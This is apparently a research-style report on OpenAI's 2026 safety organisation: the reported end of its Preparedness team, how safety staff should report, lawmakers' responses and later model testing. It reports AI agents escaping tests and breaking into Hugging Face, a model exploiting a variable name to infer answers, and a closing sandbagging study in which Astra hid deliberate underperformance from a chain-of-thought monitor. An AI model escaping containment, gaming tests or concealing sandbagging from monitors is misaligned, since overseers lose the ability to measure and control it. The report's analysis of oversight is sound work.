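The first English articles about the reported end of the Preparedness team barely mention safety researchers. CTech quoted an anonymous source but no researcher. TNW and O'Brien each named one researcher, Jan Leike, and Dent cited an unnamed "AI analyst". The articles contain more alarm than argument, although TNW set out two sides of the question of whether OpenAI is safer with a separate team for catastrophic risk or with specialists spread among the teams that build its models.

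### Who commented

Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and then joined Anthropic. His remark about "shiny products" may date from that resignation. Even if he repeated it to the Financial Times in August 2026, he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and was working for a competitor. The remark would show his general opinion of OpenAI, but not what had happened to the Preparedness team in July. TNW kept the remark when it added OpenAI's denial on 18 August, and its note contains no further comment from him.

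The CTech and TNW accounts do not mention Steven Adler or Miles Brundage, two former OpenAI employees whose views shaped earlier coverage. Adler's criticism of the 2025 Preparedness Framework and Brundage's October 2024 farewell post do not show what either thought of the FT report.

Dent's analyst compared the situation at OpenAI to a curse in the Harry Potter books, presumably the one that stops any teacher from keeping the Defence Against the Dark Arts job for more than a year. Dent connected the comparison with the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It was a joke about turnover, like Gizmodo's earlier one about Spinal Tap's drummers, not a judgment on the reported disbanding.

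The joke fits the Preparedness team rather well, though. Aleksander Mądry led the team for about nine months, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela for about eight and Dylan Scandinaro for just under six. For another ten months the team had no head. People who defend a separate team want someone with enough standing to oppose a release, which is hard to build in half a year.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The article appeared on 3 October, about seven weeks after the FT report. Because Robinson's proposal was for AI labs in general, it is part of the broader argument about how to organize safety work rather than the August reactions.

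### Pressure to release

Suppose a biologist at an AI company finds, a week before a launch, that a new model helps novices more than anyone expected. If she works for the manager responsible for the launch, he hears about it first. He can ask for another test, question her wording or argue that the result is within the margin of error. Each response may be reasonable, but together they may reduce the finding to a footnote before the reviewers see it.

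If the employee who writes a safety report works for a separate team, her manager has no launch date to meet, and the reviewers are more likely to read what she originally wrote. This matters a good deal at OpenAI because the Safety Advisory Group will ask for more evidence only if something in the report makes its members suspicious.

US nuclear regulations address the same problem by requiring that the people who check quality at a plant have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when either conflicts with safety. Companies may organize this work in various ways, provided that the checkers have real authority and can go directly to senior management. By that standard, OpenAI wouldn't need a unit called Preparedness, but it would have to show that its specialists can report a bad result to senior management without going through the people waiting to launch.

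Some statistical evidence comes from banking. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US banking companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive and was well paid relative to the chief executive. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses.

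The study doesn't prove that independence caused the difference, since a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and lend carefully. Banks also have decades of data on losses, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Still, the index gives higher scores for higher rank, and OpenAI's arrangement looks weak by that measure if the research leaders for each risk were two levels below a vice president.

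The usual answer to these arguments is that a separate team can be just as powerless. Superalignment had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, and executives still turned down its requests. A company that wants less safety work can also close a separate team with a single decision.

Having the Preparedness team also didn't prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened before the reported disbanding. The incident is evidence against the idea that a dedicated group would naturally catch whatever the rest of the company missed. It doesn't show that the team failed at its job, because it isn't clear that the team was responsible for keeping test models off the internet.

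### What specialists can change during training

The best argument for embedded specialists is that some protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, are only available while a company is building the model. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data, then tried to teach the models the missing material with further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this further training, far more than models with protections added afterwards, and showed no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

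A specialist who first sees a model during pre-release testing has missed that opportunity. She can recommend refusals, filters and account bans, but changing what the model knows would require an expensive new training run. A biologist on the team that prepares the data could have raised the problem months earlier, when it was cheap to fix.

Models also now pose dangers earlier in their development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when no release decision was pending. In November, OpenAI described its approach to frontier risk as "defense in depth across the model lifecycle", starting with containing models during research. A team that mainly supplies evidence for release decisions would become involved too late to help with that first stage.

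NASA's experience supports both this argument and the opposite one. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators criticized the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle program. They recommended an independent authority over technical requirements, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. But they also described safety staff who could either approve the engineers' analyses without real scrutiny or argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information. Independence would not have helped those staff much unless they had also known as much as the engineers.

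Defenders of a separate team can reply that OpenAI could give Preparedness staff early versions of a model and a say over training data while leaving them under their own manager. The drawback is that researchers would have to explain their plans to outsiders and wait for answers. Embedded specialists avoid this, but after a year of working toward a team's deadlines, they may come to see the risks as the team does.

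The Astra slowdown is the best recent evidence for embedding safety work instead of giving it a separate team because, if the FT report is right, the new arrangement worked the first time it was tested. OpenAI announced the slowdown about a week after it had reportedly disbanded the team, and TNW pointed out that "something inside OpenAI" had still held back a model, regardless of the organization chart.

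A week is too short to judge a reorganization, though. The people who assessed Astra had probably done most of their work under the old structure, and the Hugging Face incident had just focused attention at OpenAI on hacking. The new structure would face a harder test with a less obvious risk, no recent incident to draw attention to it, and a competitor about to release something better.

TNW proposed watching whether OpenAI announces the next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. That would reveal whether a company was hiding a problem it knew about, but not whether it had failed to notice one, which is the failure people fear when a company disbands a separate team.

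### To whom the specialists report

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, offers a more precise way to describe the dispute. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), he applied to AI companies a model that banks and many other businesses use to divide responsibility for risk:

1. The teams that build and sell a product own its risks and manage them day to day.
2. Specialists in risk advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their judgments.
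3. Internal auditors check whether the first two lines are working and report to the board, not to management.

Schuett argued that the three-lines model could reveal risks that nobody is responsible for and help directors oversee managers. The Preparedness team belonged mostly to the second line because it measured AI models that other people had built, but it also designed safeguards, which is closer to first-line work.

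In the Financial Times' account, OpenAI moved much of this second-line work into the first line, leaving the Safety Advisory Group as the main group that challenges the first line. In OpenAI's account, the specialists work under a head of safety and could still form a second line. But if the head of safety reports to the vice president of research and safety, the second line answers to someone who also runs part of the first. A bank would have the same problem if its chief risk officer reported to the head of trading.

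The argument over whether the team still exists may matter less than it seemed to in August. OpenAI could keep the Preparedness team intact but weaken it by placing it under someone responsible for delivering models. If it dispersed the specialists instead, it could still protect them fairly well by letting a manager outside research decide their pay and promotion.

European rules have moved toward Schuett's view. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI signed, calls for companies to assign separate responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them and providing assurance to the board. Under the code, a company is presumed to have done this properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring isn't also responsible for research or product development. A vice president of research and safety would not meet that condition, although OpenAI may have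 given the monitoring role to someone else.

The third line, internal audit, gets the least attention in the argument about Preparedness. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett proposed that AI companies employ auditors independent of senior management. The auditors would look for safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He conceded that auditors slow a company down, that managers can compromise their independence and that their value depends on their skill.

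Before July, an auditor assigned to compare OpenAI's monitoring with where models actually ran might have found the unmonitored runs without knowing any biology or predicting any attack. A separate Preparedness team doesn't fill this role, because auditors would have to check its work too.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's two closest competitors have not relied on a fully independent risk team either. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the company can release it. Before releasing a model, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

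That gives one named person a formal role in the decision, which OpenAI's 2025 Framework does not give to the head of Preparedness. But the officer wasn't independent of research, because Anthropic gave the post in October 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. In Schuett's terms, he worked in both the first line and the second.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the plan for handling a dangerous capability goes to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council for approval. Shane Legg, the company's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the first in 2025, and Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. A committee can bring together people who know about different risks, but its members are busy executives who depend on tests run by others.

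Both companies revise these policies often, so the details may have changed by August 2026, but the 2025 versions are still a useful comparison. All three companies mixed the people who build models with the people who judge them, and left the final decision to senior leaders. Before the FT report, OpenAI differed in having a team with its own name and head that worked on several kinds of catastrophic risk together, and critics feared losing that team.

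### A model strong in both biology and hacking

The case for keeping such specialists together is easiest to test with a model that is dangerous in two ways. GPT-5.6 Sol is close to a real example, since OpenAI rated it High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Imagine a later model that, like Sol, rates High but not Critical in biology. OpenAI has filtered dangerous documents out of the model's training data. In separate tests, it breaks into well-defended networks without help.

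Each result looks manageable on its own, but the biology rating assumes the model has only what it already knows and what its testers provide. A model that can break into networks might obtain unpublished research that its developers had kept out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, so if a model obtained such research, the filtering would protect much less than the biology tests suggest.

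The biology safeguards have a similar weakness, because filters and account bans work only while the model's requests pass through OpenAI's systems. In July, the company's agents gained administrator-level access to part of those systems. A biologist who assumes the filters will stay in place would need a cybersecurity colleague to point this out.

In a separate team, the two specialists share a manager who reads both sets of results. That manager can order a joint test, in which the model attempts a biology task inside a simulated network containing restricted files, and send the Safety Advisory Group a single report. But if the team doesn't receive the model until after training, it may recognize the combined danger too late to change anything except filters and access limits.

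When specialists work in different teams, each probably learns about their own half earlier. The biologist helps choose the training data, and the cybersecurity specialist sees hacking ability grow from one version to the next. Either could change the training. But neither has a particular reason to read the other's results, so the Safety Advisory Group may be the first to see both, shortly before release.

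OpenAI's description falls between these two. The leaders for biology and cybersecurity both report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, who could connect their findings. But she also supervises the rest of the company's safety work, so she may depend on one of them to raise the question.

| | Separate team under one head | Specialists in different model teams | Research leaders under the head of safety |
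|---|---|---|---|
| When specialists learn about the model | Possibly late, unless they have early access | Early | Depends on their access to the model teams |
| Who is likely to notice the combined risk | The head of the team | Members of the Safety Advisory Group | The head of safety |
| Who can change the training | The model's developers, on the team's advice | The specialists and their colleagues | The model's developers, on the leaders' advice |
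| Who could weaken a warning before review | The head of the team | A manager with a launch date | The head of safety, or the executive above her |
| Who can stop the release | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The same | The same |

The last row is the same for every arrangement because the 2025 Framework gives the decision to the same people. The arrangements differ in how likely those people are to hear about the combined risk, and how early. An early warning matters most near the Critical threshold, where OpenAI can't wait until the release review to put safeguards in place.

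The Framework sets its thresholds one category at a time, so even a separate team could follow it closely and write an accurate report on biology and another on cybersecurity without asking how one affects the other. Specialists are more likely to ask if they work together, but the thresholds don't require them to.

OpenAI could reduce this risk without settling the argument over teams. It could require every Capabilities Report to list the assumptions behind it about the model's other abilities, and have a specialist from another field check them. A biology report would then have to include the caveat that its rating holds only if the model can't break into outside networks, and a cybersecurity specialist would have to agree before the report went to the Safety Advisory Group.

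That would put more weight on the advisory group. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October, after OpenAI had fired them, so it was evidently still part of the company's oversight then.

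## What lawmakers and regulators said

No lawmaker or regulator is known to have responded to the report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. Members of Congress, state attorneys general and state legislators wrote to OpenAI repeatedly between July and October 2026, but their letters were about the Hugging Face incident and, in October, about employees the company had fired.

Several letters from lawmakers and regulators predate the FT report. Three official documents from the weeks after it do not mention the Preparedness team: a subpoena that Alabama issued on 20 August, a letter from Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 2 September, and one from Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut on 9 September.

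TNW's article about the reported disbanding mentions that House Democrats had demanded answers and that Britain's regulator was monitoring the problem, but both were reacting to rogue AI agents, not to a change in OpenAI's staff. Software wrote the OECD monitor's entry, so it isn't a regulator's response.

Lawmakers probably found the incident easier to act on than the FT report. OpenAI had admitted that its models broke into another company, which may have been a crime, but it denied the FT report within days.

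### Letters from before the report

In the earliest letter, on 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. In the letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, they worried that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also warned that safeguards against misuse can stop network defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack.

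In a 3 August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve its records and ensure that no employee suffered for lawful whistleblowing. They also told it to stop tests that push models toward advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI took their questions "seriously", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

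About two weeks before the FT report, the attorneys general formally demanded that OpenAI keep eleven kinds of records, including anything about policies or oversight meant to keep its tests safe and any complaint or recommendation about extra safeguards. Both categories are broad enough to include some of the Preparedness team's documents, which might show how the team worked.

On 10 August, Sanders (2026), an independent senator from Vermont, told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. He reminded Altman that OpenAI had promised in 2025 that if its AI reached a critical threshold, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place, and he wrote, "That moment is here."

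Sanders used "critical" more loosely than OpenAI does. He cited the escaped models, news that AI had been used to create new viruses, and the CIA director's comparison of AI models to nuclear weapons, but no result from a test under the Preparedness Framework. His claim was still close to correct, since OpenAI had warned three days earlier that Astra might meet its Critical threshold.

In September he announced a bill, sponsored in the House by Casar, to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) also reported that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies had failed in Congress.

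### Casar's question about who classified the models

Also on 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 23 questions. They gave OpenAI two weeks to answer and to publish the logs of the incident (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The same day, Casar led a separate group that asked the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

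Question 11 bears most directly on who was responsible for preparedness. The members asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, on what date, and who had made the classification. They also asked which safeguards that classification required and whether OpenAI had put them in place before the test began.

Part of the answer was already public for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two main models in the attack. OpenAI had rated it High in cybersecurity in a system card dated 9 July, a day after the main part of the attack began. No comparable document seems to exist for the other, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

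The prototype's level matters because the Framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, but during development for a Critical one. If OpenAI had rated the prototype High, testing it without the release safeguards would have complied with that rule. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI should already have had safeguards in place. If nobody had rated it, OpenAI had let a very capable hacking model run without first deciding which rules applied.

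The correct answer to "By whom" could be either the staff who wrote the Capabilities Report or the Safety Advisory Group, which decides on the level. A full reply would have shown whether the Preparedness team wrote the report on each model, and perhaps who signed it.

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, two weeks after it denied the FT report. It mainly referred him to material that it or others had already published, including a talk at a security conference, its blog post of 26 August and the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. In a letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said OpenAI had left questions unanswered, including the one about classification.

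Casar asked who had classified the models before the attack, when by every account the team still existed, so OpenAI's failure to answer doesn't support the report that the team was gone. OpenAI also left many unrelated questions unanswered, such as how often its models had reached the internet without permission and what happened to the data they took. Still, naming the people responsible and saying whether they still had the job would have been a natural way to back up the denial.

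In question 22, the members accused OpenAI of already interpreting the Framework in its own favor. In February 2026, they wrote, OpenAI had released a model that it rated High in cybersecurity but left out some of the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the Framework prescribed. OpenAI justified this by saying that the model could not act on its own for long periods, though it had admitted that it lacked good tests for that ability. The members asked what OpenAI would do now that its models had clearly acted on their own. In doubtful cases like this one, the decision depends heavily on who at the company interprets the Framework.

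OpenAI told Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that it was working toward shutting models down automatically after severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Until that system is in place, staff who receive an alert have to pause the activity themselves if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

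Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. He sent a similar letter to Anthropic, whose answers he also rejected. He accused both companies of not treating the incidents seriously enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

### Alabama's subpoena

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) came within a week of the FT report, sooner than any other official document about OpenAI's safety practices. It contains sixteen requests about the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's testing. It cites a Hugging Face web page as it stood on 19 August, so the drafters must still have been working on it after OpenAI issued its denial. They either chose not to add a question about the team or didn't think of one.

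In Request 14, Alabama asked for all material on any policy, procedure or oversight meant to keep OpenAI's tests safe, including concerns that such oversight was missing. An internal memo objecting to the breakup of the Preparedness team would probably fall under that request if it discussed the safety of testing.

Request 8, which was more troubling for staff, required OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* argued that this request and the attorneys general's earlier demand to protect whistleblowers "work together". They can also conflict, because OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics to comply, and some people may keep quiet if they expect to appear on it.

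Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced the subpoena on 24 August and said he was investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI told CNN it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the findings. OpenAI released its technical report two days later. The company had until 14 September to answer the subpoena, which stated no penalty for failing to respond, according to The Next Web.

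### Senators in September

Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, sent Altman seven questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. He accused OpenAI of limiting the outside investigation of its agents and asked why it had released Astra when the company itself called the model "less monitorable".

Blumenthal did ask about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors separate from both the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. He wanted to know when the committee had learned of the break-ins, what part it had played in overseeing the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations.

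The committee matters legally because of a deal OpenAI made when it restructured its business in October 2025, a plan the attorneys general of California and Delaware had scrutinized. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can step in on AI safety through a special committee. Delaware's conditions for not opposing the restructuring gave the committee power to require safeguards and halt a release. The two states secured a committee of directors to oversee safety, but they didn't require any particular research team to supply it with evidence.

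Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 10 September that he had sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, and had asked for documents on its internal policies and procedures. He called it "reckless" to keep testing after staff had seen agents misbehave and complained that OpenAI had blacked out important details in its report. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported that he also asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Neither account mentions the Preparedness team.

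Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered both senators through the press. He said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, ABC News reported.

The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* suggested better questions for Hawley to pursue: why OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July, who authorized the restart, and who, if anyone, had heard about the warning signs that staff saw in late May. The answers would show who was actually making safety decisions that summer, which the public argument over the Preparedness team had not settled.

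The same article grouped Hawley's investigation with one by 42 attorneys general. The attorneys general began theirs in June, before the attack and the FT report, so it can't be a response to either.

OpenAI also asked Congress, on 9 September, for mandatory national rules on AI safety, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. The rules would require OpenAI to disclose a failure like July's, but as The Next Web described the proposal, the company could still organize its safety staff as it liked.

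### State legislators and the October letter

Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who each wrote a state AI law, responded to the incident and Astra's release by calling on the leading AI companies to agree to slow development until safety research catches up. Independent outsiders would verify that the companies complied. The California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* doesn't mention the Preparedness team, though Wiener wrote the California law under which a change to OpenAI's safety organization might matter most.

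In October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats pressed OpenAI again after it fired three researchers. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). OpenAI had said it fired the researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

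Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote in their letter of 29 October that two employees had warned executives months before the incident that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Casar had asked in August whether anyone had warned the company, but OpenAI's reply did not mention these employees. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions.

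If the story about the warnings is accurate, it supports the argument for having safety staff report to managers who have no launch date to meet. It is unclear from the story whether the two employees belonged to the Preparedness team, and the exchange took place before the team was reportedly disbanded.

### What the law required in August 2026

None of the main laws on advanced AI required OpenAI to keep a dedicated team for catastrophic risk. They set out what a company must assess, publish and report, and mostly let the company decide who does the work.

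| Rules | Status in August 2026 | Main duty affecting safety staff | Dedicated team required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including internal governance | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but not in force until January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | No |
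| EU code of practice | Voluntary; OpenAI had signed it | Assign responsibility for risks and provide enough resources | No |

SB 53, which Wiener wrote, applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company has to publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, when it applies safeguards and how it makes sure its staff carry out the plan. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

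SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework, so the framework can create duties that the law itself doesn't contain. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework promised a dedicated team, but the 2025 version dropped that promise. If the 2023 version had still been in force in 2026 and formed part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, disbanding the team could have broken the law. The May 2026 companion document mentions a Head of Preparedness, but to abolish that post, OpenAI would probably only have to amend the text and explain any significant change.

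The law leaves room for argument even where a framework is fairly specific. In February, Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report had clarified ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework. Casar's question 22 appears to concern the same dispute about safeguards. If a company can clarify its framework in the same document that describes a release, outsiders will find it hard to prove a violation.

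SB 53 also bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI therefore took some legal risk if its claim that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" was false. But the fine is tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and "team" is vague enough to make a case difficult.

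The law protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of the most serious safety incidents. A biologist who moved from the Preparedness team to a model team would still qualify if she kept those duties, but might lose some protection if her new manager gave her mainly product work.

New York came slightly closer to regulating how companies are organized. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 required companies to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Even under the earlier text, OpenAI could have given the duty to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, without keeping a Preparedness team under her. Didech's 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires outside safety auditors.

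### The European rules and the Commission's plans

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. It asks companies to divide responsibility for risk and to give the people in charge enough staff, money, computing power and information. A reorganization that left OpenAI's biology specialists without these resources would therefore be a problem under the code, even if OpenAI kept a team called Preparedness. Disbanding the team would be fine if the specialists received more resources as a result.

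It is less clear whether the reporting duty covered the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web reported that OpenAI says the main model was internal and never on the market. That argument is weaker for Sol, whose system card came out two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web separately reported that the duty starts in August 2027. That date probably comes from a grace period for models on sale before August 2025, which would not cover Sol.

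Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The report attributed the plan to the companies' disclosure that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems, not to any change to the Preparedness team. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission does have authority, it could demand documents showing who was responsible for the models in July, which Casar had requested from OpenAI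 without success.

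## September to December 2026: later evidence about OpenAI's safety work

OpenAI kept rating its models under the Preparedness Framework after it reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. In September it gave a model a Critical rating for the first time and published ratings for two others. But it disclosed far less about who was doing the testing.

### The first Critical rating

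OpenAI warned on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results from "the past few days" and experts' assessments. If the Financial Times had the date right, the Preparedness team had been gone for about a week by then. The testers had probably designed most of the tests before the team was disbanded.

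At least one test was newer. Astra had scored 100% at turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI labeled the set "June–August 2026", so it can't have finished the set before the reported disbanding. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on this set, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

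OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into the browser. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, Astra took 29 hours to break a build that lacked some protections and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. In separate tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

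The Critical threshold is about hardened targets, so OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to argue for a High rating, which requires safeguards only before release. It chose the stricter rating, which counts in its favor. Critics can answer that hacking was the one risk nobody at OpenAI could have overlooked that summer. They can also point out that Astra's card still uses the 2025 definition of Critical, though OpenAI wrote that year that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level.

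### How the tests changed

OpenAI replaced a good many of its tests between the GPT-5.6 card in July and the Astra card in September.

| Category | Dropped | Added | Astra's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Picking the protein that binds to a target; designing DNA | Predicting how changes affect a human protein, which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve | High |
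| Cybersecurity | Two older hacking benchmarks and a third test of vulnerability research | The recent V8 flaws; taking programs apart without their source code; 22 targets modeled on parts of OpenAI's own systems | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | None | None | Below High |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden a rising score by switching tests. It reported Astra's results on the two discarded biology tests one last time, and both were far below the Critical indicators. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests for comparison. Astra did better than Sol at predicting the behavior of the human protein (0.40 against 0.30, with an indicator of 0.60) and slightly better on the coronaviruses, but worse at predicting the evolving virus.

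OpenAI had good reasons to drop the two biology tests. On the protein test, some early versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a variable name containing "single_true". The DNA test compared the model's designs with another AI model's predictions, so a high score might not have reflected how well the designs would work in a laboratory. All three replacements use unpublished experimental data. The new indicators are less firm, though, since OpenAI called them preliminary and set them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

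The four biology tests for the High threshold stayed the same, and Astra passed three of them, as GPT-5.6 had. On one of those three, Astra refused so many questions that it scored 63.3%, below the 80% indicator. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%, and treated the test as passed.

The tests became harder, which supports OpenAI's claim that its preparedness work continued. If OpenAI had been winding that work down, the tests would probably have become fewer or more out of date. But OpenAI began preparing the new biology tests before it started testing Astra, so the specialists probably started them under the old structure. The tests for self-improvement, the area Dylan Scandinaro had reportedly moved to, hadn't changed since July, though two months is too short a time to conclude much from that.

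### Who did the work

On 22 September, OpenAI added ratings for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to the same card. It rated both High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement, the same ratings it had given their predecessors. The Safety Advisory Group recommended that neither model count as Critical in cybersecurity. For all three GPT-6 models, the group reviewed an internal report on safeguards and made a recommendation before OpenAI's leaders approved the launch. So the group was still reviewing models after its former chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left in July.

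OpenAI doesn't name the people below that level. In the sections on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, it credits "internal experts" and its own subject-matter experts but never mentions a Preparedness team. That omission supports neither side, because the 2025 Framework doesn't name the team either, and the card's "Preparedness" heading refers to the policy.

Astra is also close to the case that worries defenders of a separate team, a model that is dangerous in both hacking and biology. OpenAI assessed the two abilities separately and reported no joint test. Its biology rating includes no caveat that Astra might use its hacking skills to steal restricted research. The Framework doesn't require a joint test, and OpenAI keeps some details of its safeguards private, so these omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI had disbanded the team. They do show that its published process still treats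 each danger mostly on its own.

OpenAI's board provides another check, separate from the staff, through its Safety and Security Committee. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, drew attention to Zico Kolter's court testimony about the committee. Kolter said it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The campaign found this encouraging, but it also saw warning signs that the nonprofit was not supervising the company independently enough, including the Hugging Face incident. Kolter testified in May, so he can't have been describing how the committee worked after the reported disbanding.

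### Models that can hide their abilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities work only if the model performs as well as it can. To see what happens when a model underperforms, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge. Both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then checked their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, for signs of cheating. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught Sol nearly every time but caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed.

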